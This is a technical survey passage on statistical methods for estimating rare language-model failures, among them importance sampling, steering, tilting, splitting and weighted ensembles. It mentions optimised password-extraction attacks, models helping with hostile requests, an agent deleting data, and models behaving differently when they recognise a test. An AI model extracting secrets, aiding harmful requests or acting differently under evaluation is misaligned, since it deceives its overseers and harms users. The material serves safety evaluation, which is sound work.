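Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecast. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test and a large mock deployment, use the test to forecast the worst scores in the deployment, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast error. In the password game, about 3 prompts in 1,000 were optimised attacks, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none. This training cut the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, while ordinary safety training and correcting the forecast without changing the model each cut it by a factor of less than 6. The trained model also became far less likely to reveal the password.

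In the first attempts on the toxic WildChat prompts, training cut the forecast error sharply, by an average factor of 326 for the 4-billion-parameter model, but the models then mostly produced asterisks instead of usable replies. A gentler version of the training, tried on the smallest model, cut the error by a factor of 3.2, and that model still answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally.

The method also needs a large and varied set of prompts to train on. A developer who has never seen a cipher query can't include one in the mock deployment, so the training may leave that part of the tail as unpredictable as before.

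## Oversampling rare failures and correcting for it

Forecasts about large deployments start from the elicitation probability of individual queries, which takes many samples to measure when it is small. If a failure occurs in one answer in 10,000, a tester using ordinary sampling needs about 10 million answers to measure the rate to within 3%. Importance sampling can reach the same precision with far fewer. The tester draws answers from a proposal distribution, which is altered to make failures common, and then corrects the estimate for the alteration.

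### Deriving the correction

Let p(y) be the probability that the model gives answer y to a certain prompt, and let h(y) be 1 if that answer is a failure and 0 if it isn't. The failure rate μ is the total probability of all the failing answers:

μ = Σ<sub>y</sub> p(y) h(y)

Let q(y) be the probability of the same answer under the proposal. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(y) leaves the sum unchanged:

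μ = Σ<sub>y</sub> q(y) × [p(y) ÷ q(y)] × h(y)

The right-hand side is an average over answers drawn from the proposal, in which each failure counts as p(y) ÷ q(y) instead of 1. This ratio is the answer's weight, w(y). The tester draws N answers from the proposal, adds up the weights of the failures and divides by N:

estimate = (1 ÷ N) × Σ<sub>i</sub> w(y<sub>i</sub>) h(y<sub>i</sub>)

Suppose a model helps with a hostile request once in 10,000 answers, and under the proposal it helps half the time. Each helpful answer then has a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.5, or 0.0002. About 500 of 1,000 answers drawn from the proposal will be helpful, so the estimated failure rate is 500 × 0.0002 ÷ 1,000, which is 1 in 10,000. The standard error is about 3% of that estimate. Sampling from the model directly would take about 10 million answers to reach the same precision.

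The proposal is a stress with an acceleration factor of 5,000, but the tester doesn't need an equivalent of the Arrhenius equation. A language model gives a probability for every token, so the tester can multiply these together and calculate exactly how much more likely the proposal made each answer. This ratio, q(y) ÷ p(y), is the acceleration factor for each individual failure, and the factors don't have to follow any curve.

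The correction is valid only if every failing answer that the model can give has some chance of appearing under the proposal. Its precision depends on two things, which Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate in a formula:

(relative error)² = (1 ÷ N) × [(1 − r) ÷ r + D ÷ r]

r is the failure rate under the proposal. D is zero if the proposal makes every failing answer more likely by the same factor, and grows as the factors become more uneven. A proposal that fails more often can therefore give a worse estimate if it strongly favours some failures over others.

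### A failure route that the proposal misses

Suppose the failure rate is still 1 in 10,000, but the model fails in two ways. In 20% of failures, it misreads the request as harmless. In the other 80%, it recognises the danger, begins with a warning and then answers anyway. The proposal produces the first kind of failure half the time and never produces the second.

Each failure in the sample now has a weight of 0.00002 ÷ 0.5, or 0.00004. With 1,000 draws the estimate is about 2 × 10⁻⁵, a fifth of the true rate, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.9 to 2.1 × 10⁻⁵. More draws would narrow the interval without correcting the estimate. The result looks precise, but the test misses the main cause of failure in use, as the engineer's test of hot lamps did.

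In practice, a proposal rarely gives any answer a probability of exactly zero. Suppose it produces the second kind of failure once in a million draws. The estimate is then correct on average, but the estimate from any single test is far off. In about 999 of 1,000 tests with 1,000 draws each, the second kind doesn't appear and the estimate is still 2 × 10⁻⁵. In the remaining test, it appears once with a weight of 80, and the estimate jumps to 8%, which is 800 times too high.

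Testers usually check a proposal by measuring how evenly the weights are spread. In this example the observed weights are all equal, so the proposal would pass. Yang and colleagues warn that observed weights can't prove that a proposal covers failures nobody has seen.

Squared relative error, a common measure of accuracy, can also hide the problem. It penalises an underestimate by at most 1, however bad, while an estimate ten times too high scores 81. Yang and colleagues' worst estimates were for an event with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰. These estimates were scattered and mostly too low, yet by squared relative error this event showed the largest improvement over ordinary sampling. They therefore measure error in factors of ten, so that an estimate ten times too low counts as just as wrong as one ten times too high.

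One safeguard is to draw some of the answers from the unaltered model. If a tenth of the draws come from it, no weight can exceed 10, so an unexpected failure distorts the estimate less. But 100 draws from the unaltered model have less than a 1% chance of including the missing kind of failure. A 95% chance would take about 37,000 such draws, so the safeguard needs few draws only when failures are common enough to find without importance sampling.

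### Altering the model

Angell and colleagues create their proposal by steering the model's internal activity towards harmful answers. They compare many versions of the proposal on a tenth of the requests and choose the one that should give the smallest error. Stronger steering produces more failures but makes the importance weights less even, so the strongest version isn't necessarily the best.

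The tests covered five open models and 313 harmful requests. For most requests, the estimate from 1,000 draws from the proposal distribution agreed with the estimate from 10,000 ordinary samples. The method generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples for the same accuracy, and it could estimate rates of around 10⁻⁴ from 500 draws. It also worked for flattery and invented facts in answers to harmless questions, and it reduced the number of samples needed more for the rarer of the two.

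These checks don't cover very low failure rates. At a rate of 10⁻⁴, 10,000 ordinary samples contain one failure on average, and the comparison excluded requests with no failures in those samples. The estimate of 5 in a trillion for one request to Phi-4 therefore has no independent check. For the same request, the estimate for Qwen2.5-7B was exactly zero, presumably because none of the draws counted as harmful. A reworded version of the request had an estimated failure rate of 14%.

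Yang and colleagues alter the model's weights instead. They train a copy to fail more often, penalize it for straying from the original's probabilities, and use it as the proposal. The training uses a graded signal related to the failure, so it needs no examples of the failure itself. The tester still calculates the original model's failure rate.

The tests covered 319 events on GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). Most of the events were the appearance of a particular token in a continuation of 10 to 50 tokens. Such an event is very different from a dangerous failure, but its true probability is easy to establish. The model computes the target token's probability at every step, whether or not that token is sampled, so ordinary runs give a precise probability even for an event that never occurs in them. The researchers could therefore check estimates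 of probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹.

For events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ in 50-token texts, the method needed about 1,100 draws to estimate the probability to within a factor of ten in 95% of runs. Ordinary sampling would need about 92 million. Training the copy takes far more computation than the draws, but the total computation was still about 950 times lower than for ordinary sampling.

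The method's advantage over ordinary sampling shrinks quickly as events become more common or more complicated. For one three-word sequence with a probability of 0.26%, the method took about 59 times as much computation as ordinary sampling. It also needed more draws when three words could appear in any order than when the order was fixed, because the proposal had to cover more ways the event could occur. Gemma-2 needed about four times as many draws as GPT-2 for single tokens of similar rarity, so the results may not carry over to much larger models.

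### Altering the questions

When failures depend mainly on the input, a tester can oversample the inputs that tend to cause them instead of altering the model. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) did this with school mathematics problems in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*. Each of nine templates had about 100,000 versions with different names and numbers. Their procedure starts by sampling all versions with equal probability, then repeatedly shifts the sampling towards the names and numbers that appear in failures.

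The failures were very concentrated. In a problem about a juggler's coloured balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures involved the fraction 2/7. In another problem, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite failed repeatedly on 35 × 43. The method needed 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling on that problem, which was by far the largest saving. The next largest was about 17-fold, most were more than twofold, and a few problems showed almost no saving.

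The largest saving also depended on having the model answer each question 16 times and taking the majority answer, which removes random errors but leaves systematic ones. With four answers per question, the saving on the same problem was only 6%. The procedure also needs some failures to start from, because it can't determine which direction to shift from a batch without any.

Even these small models were more than 99.9% accurate on some templates. An ordinary benchmark would barely distinguish models that accurate, but Kim and colleagues could still tell them apart. On one template, Qwen2.5-Math-7B failed 0.061% of the time and gpt-oss-20b failed 0.025% of the time.

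### Tilting and temperature

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, use exponential tilting, a standard tool in statistical physics. They give each answer a score φ(y), such as how hard it is to read, and define a new distribution:

p<sub>λ</sub>(y) = p(y) exp(−λ φ(y)) ÷ Z(λ)

The number λ sets the direction and strength of the tilt, and Z(λ) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. At λ = 0 this is the original model.

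Tilting includes temperature as a special case. If the score is the logarithm of the answer's own probability, then exp(−λ log p(y)) is p(y)<sup>−λ</sup>, and the tilted distribution becomes

p<sub>λ</sub>(y) = p(y)<sup>1 − λ</sup> ÷ Z(λ)

Applying a temperature T to whole answers raises each probability to the power 1 ÷ T. The two are therefore the same when 1 ÷ T = 1 − λ, which gives

T = 1 ÷ (1 − λ)

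A tilt of λ = 0.5 is equivalent to sampling whole answers at a temperature of 2. A tester can correct exactly for this temperature stress by weighting each answer by p(y) ÷ p<sub>λ</sub>(y), which equals Z(λ) × p(y)<sup>λ</sup>.

In the earlier example of harmful and garbled answers, the harmful answer had a probability of 10⁻⁴ at T = 1 and just under 0.5% at T = 2. At T = 2, the safe, harmful and garbled answers contribute 1, 0.01 and 1 to Z, for a total of 2.01. The harmful answer's weight is 2.01 × (10⁻⁴)<sup>0.5</sup>, or 0.0201. Multiplying its 0.4975% probability at T = 2 by this weight recovers the original 0.01%. The crossover no longer distorts the forecast, although garbled answers still use up half the draws.

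The correction is simpler for ordinary sampling temperature, which acts on one token at a time and so leaves no unknown Z. An answer's weight is the product, over its tokens, of each token's probability at the service temperature divided by its probability at the raised temperature. Straight-line forecasts from T = 1.5 and T = 2 were too low for all seven models that Howard and colleagues tested. Reweighting the same answers would avoid assuming a straight line, although the weights of long answers can be very uneven. The test must also be able to produce every token that the service could, since truncation could otherwise remove a whole way of failing.

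For most scores, nobody can sample directly from the tilted distribution, so Dorman and colleagues start with one complete answer and have the model rewrite everything after a random point. They always accept the new version if the tilt favours it, and otherwise accept it only some of the time. After many steps, the collected versions follow the tilted distribution. They repeat this for several values of λ and combine the results to estimate each Z.

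Researchers tried the method on a model with 8 million parameters that writes children's stories, to estimate how often it produces text that is very hard to read. Tilting reached outcomes orders of magnitude rarer than ordinary sampling did with about the same number of generated tokens, enough for 4.2 million ordinary stories. Many of the most extreme stories were repetitive, such as one in which a rhinoceros's name turned into dozens of repetitions of "ru". The model gave this text a high probability although nothing like it was in its training data. A tester who had studied only moderately difficult stories might not have expected the model to fail this way.

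Estimates for the rarest events are rough. When the researchers doubled the number of steps, some estimates changed by nearly 100%, so the researchers trust only the order of magnitude. Yang and colleagues later tested the method on events with known probabilities. It was accurate for moderately rare events but found no examples of events with probabilities below about 10⁻⁵, even with 1.38 times as much computation as Yang and colleagues' own method.

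### Reaching a rare failure in stages

Splitting methods divide a rare failure into a series of less rare steps. If an answer must pass through stages F<sub>1</sub>, F<sub>2</sub> and so on before it reaches the failure F<sub>m</sub>, then

P(F<sub>m</sub>) = P(F<sub>1</sub>) × P(F<sub>2</sub> | F<sub>1</sub>) × … × P(F<sub>m</sub> | F<sub>m−1</sub>)

The probability of the failure is the product of the chances of reaching each stage from the one before. If there are four steps, each with a chance of one in ten, the failure has a probability of one in 10,000, but a tester can measure each step's chance with a few hundred samples.

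RareTrap, the method that Eshra and colleagues used on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, estimates how often a model gives extremely long answers by raising a length threshold in steps. It sends the model 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 100 that produced the longest answers. It then makes small changes to those prompts, accepting a changed prompt only if its answer is still above the current threshold, and raises the threshold again. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the thresholds rose from 878 tokens to 1,719, 8,118 and finally 20,000. Based on 3,700 runs, the estimated chance of an answer that long was about 1 in 3,000. The same number of ordinary runs would produce about one such answer.

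Eshra and colleagues warn that their figures are controlled reference measures, not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. Each prompt is a string of 40 tokens drawn at random from another model's vocabulary, and the choice of vocabulary can greatly change the measured rate. One Nemotron model ran past 20,000 tokens on 54.5% of prompts built from its own vocabulary, but on only 0.93% of those built from a small Qwen model's. Claude's provider also blocked 73% of the initial prompts. The method agreed with ordinary sampling in the four settings where the researchers compared them, but they make no claim about its accuracy for much rarer failures.

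Splitting needs a score that rises as a run approaches the failure, but some failures happen without warning. Yang and colleagues use the example of an agent that deletes important data. Whether the agent deleted the data has a clear answer, but there may be no natural measure of how close it came to doing so. If most deletions come without any earlier sign, the first stage will usually discard the runs that would have led to them.

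Weighted ensembles apply splitting to half-written answers. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, pause a set of answers at several points and group those that look alike. Suppose 95 of 100 unfinished answers look harmless and 5 look likely to end in a failure. The method might run 50 continuations from each group. Each continuation from the harmless group then carries a weight of 0.95 ÷ 50, and each one from the other group carries 0.05 ÷ 50, so both groups keep their original shares. At the end, the tester adds up the weights of the failures.

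Every continuation comes from the unaltered model, so the estimate is correct on average however the tester forms the groups, though poor grouping wastes samples. For a toxic story with a probability of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, random grouping found at least one failure in 9% of runs. Grouping first by the model's internal activity, and later by how toxic the text already was, raised this to 97%. Ordinary sampling with the same number of answers, 14,336, would find one in 16% of runs. But the best version was only about as accurate as ordinary sampling with twice as many answers, and a single estimate could easily be wrong by more than its own size.

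The same researchers measured something close to a missed failure route. They set up several methods to find stories above a high level of toxicity, then reused the samples to estimate how many exceeded a lower level. Two methods that draw from altered proposals, including that of Angell and colleagues, had been within 8% of the true rate at the high level but underestimated the rate at the lower level by about 60%. Weighted ensembles were off by 1% to 14%. The proposals weren't built for the lower level, so this isn't a fault in their normal use, but it shows how far an estimate can fall short when many failures lie outside the region a proposal favours.

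Liu and colleagues also report smaller errors than those two methods on harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. This result is weaker because two of the three failures, with rates of 2.6% and 3.8%, were common enough for ordinary sampling to estimate more accurately. With the same budget, ordinary sampling would typically be off by 7% to 9% on these, compared with 14% and 16% for weighted ensembles.

The methods differ in what they change and in the access they need. The savings in the table come from different models and failures, so they don't show which method saves the most.

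| Method | What it alters | What the tester needs | Rarest rate checked | Reported saving over ordinary sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation steering (Angell and colleagues) | The model's internal activity | Model weights; examples of good and bad answers | About 10⁻⁴ | 10 to 20 times fewer samples |
| Altered weights (Yang and colleagues) | The weights of a copy | Model weights; a graded training signal | 10⁻⁹ | Over 800 times less computation for single tokens rarer than 10⁻⁷ on GPT-2 |
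| Exponential tilting (Dorman and colleagues) | The probability of each whole answer | Rewritten answers; a graded score | About 10⁻⁵, in Yang and colleagues' test | No single figure |
| Learned inputs (Kim and colleagues) | The mix of questions | A list of possible questions with correct answers | About 10⁻⁴ | Up to 156 times fewer runs, often 2 to 10 |
| RareTrap (Eshra and colleagues) | The prompts, in stages | Answers only; a graded score | Rates that ordinary sampling can reach | No single figure |
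| Weighted ensembles (Liu and colleagues) | How often each unfinished answer continues | Unfinished answers; internal activity for the best results | About 10⁻⁵ | Up to about 2 times fewer samples |

### Obstacles with deployed models

Outside auditors can't use most of these methods on closed models, because they have neither the model's weights nor the full token probabilities. RareTrap needs only the model's answers. Tilting needs little more, but the service has to let the tester resume an answer from the middle. Reasoning models are harder to handle because the weight that corrects for oversampling has to cover the reasoning as well as the final answer. Angell and colleagues give a formula for this but didn't test it, and auditors who can't see the reasoning can't apply it.

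Long agent runs make the weights unstable. If the model's probability for each token is 5% higher than the proposal's, the weight of a 50-token answer is 11. For a 500-token answer it is 39 billion, and one such answer would outweigh all the others. Yang and colleagues tested texts of at most 50 tokens, while an agent may write many thousands. Replies from users and tools don't add to the problem because their probabilities are the same under the model and the proposal, so they cancel out. The tester still has to simulate them realistically.

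Oversampling failures doesn't reduce the need for an accurate grader. In the first example, half of the proposal's answers are refusals with a weight of about 2, while a real failure has a weight of 0.0002. If the grader wrongly marks one refusal as harmful, the mistake counts as much as 10,000 real failures and raises the estimate from 1 in 10,000 to 21 in 10,000.

Grading errors also complicate the evidence that harmful answers are widespread. When Angell and colleagues took one answer per request with greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. A grader that wrongly marked an average of one in 10,000 harmless answers as harmful would flag 63% of requests even if the model never failed. Olmo-3-7B gave at least one harmful answer to only 17.9% of requests, so the grader's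 error rate on Olmo's refusals must have been lower than that, but it may have been higher on Llama's.

Finally, the correction recovers the failure rate under the reference distribution the tester chooses, which may not match real use. Kim and colleagues treat every version of a school problem as equally likely, and Angell and colleagues use a fixed list of harmful requests. If a model recognises such a request as a test, the corrected figure accurately measures how often the model fails when it thinks it is being tested, which may differ from how often it fails in use.

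Replayed conversations would be a better reference, and Williams and colleagues suggested oversampling the risky ones. Model B from the red-teaming example fails on 5% of hostile queries and 1 in 10,000 ordinary ones. Suppose one query in 10,000 is hostile, and a company replays 5,000 queries of each kind and weights them correctly. There is a 61% chance that no ordinary query fails, in which case the company would estimate 5 failures per million queries, when the true figure is 105. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one ordinary failure, it would have to replay about 30,000 ordinary queries.
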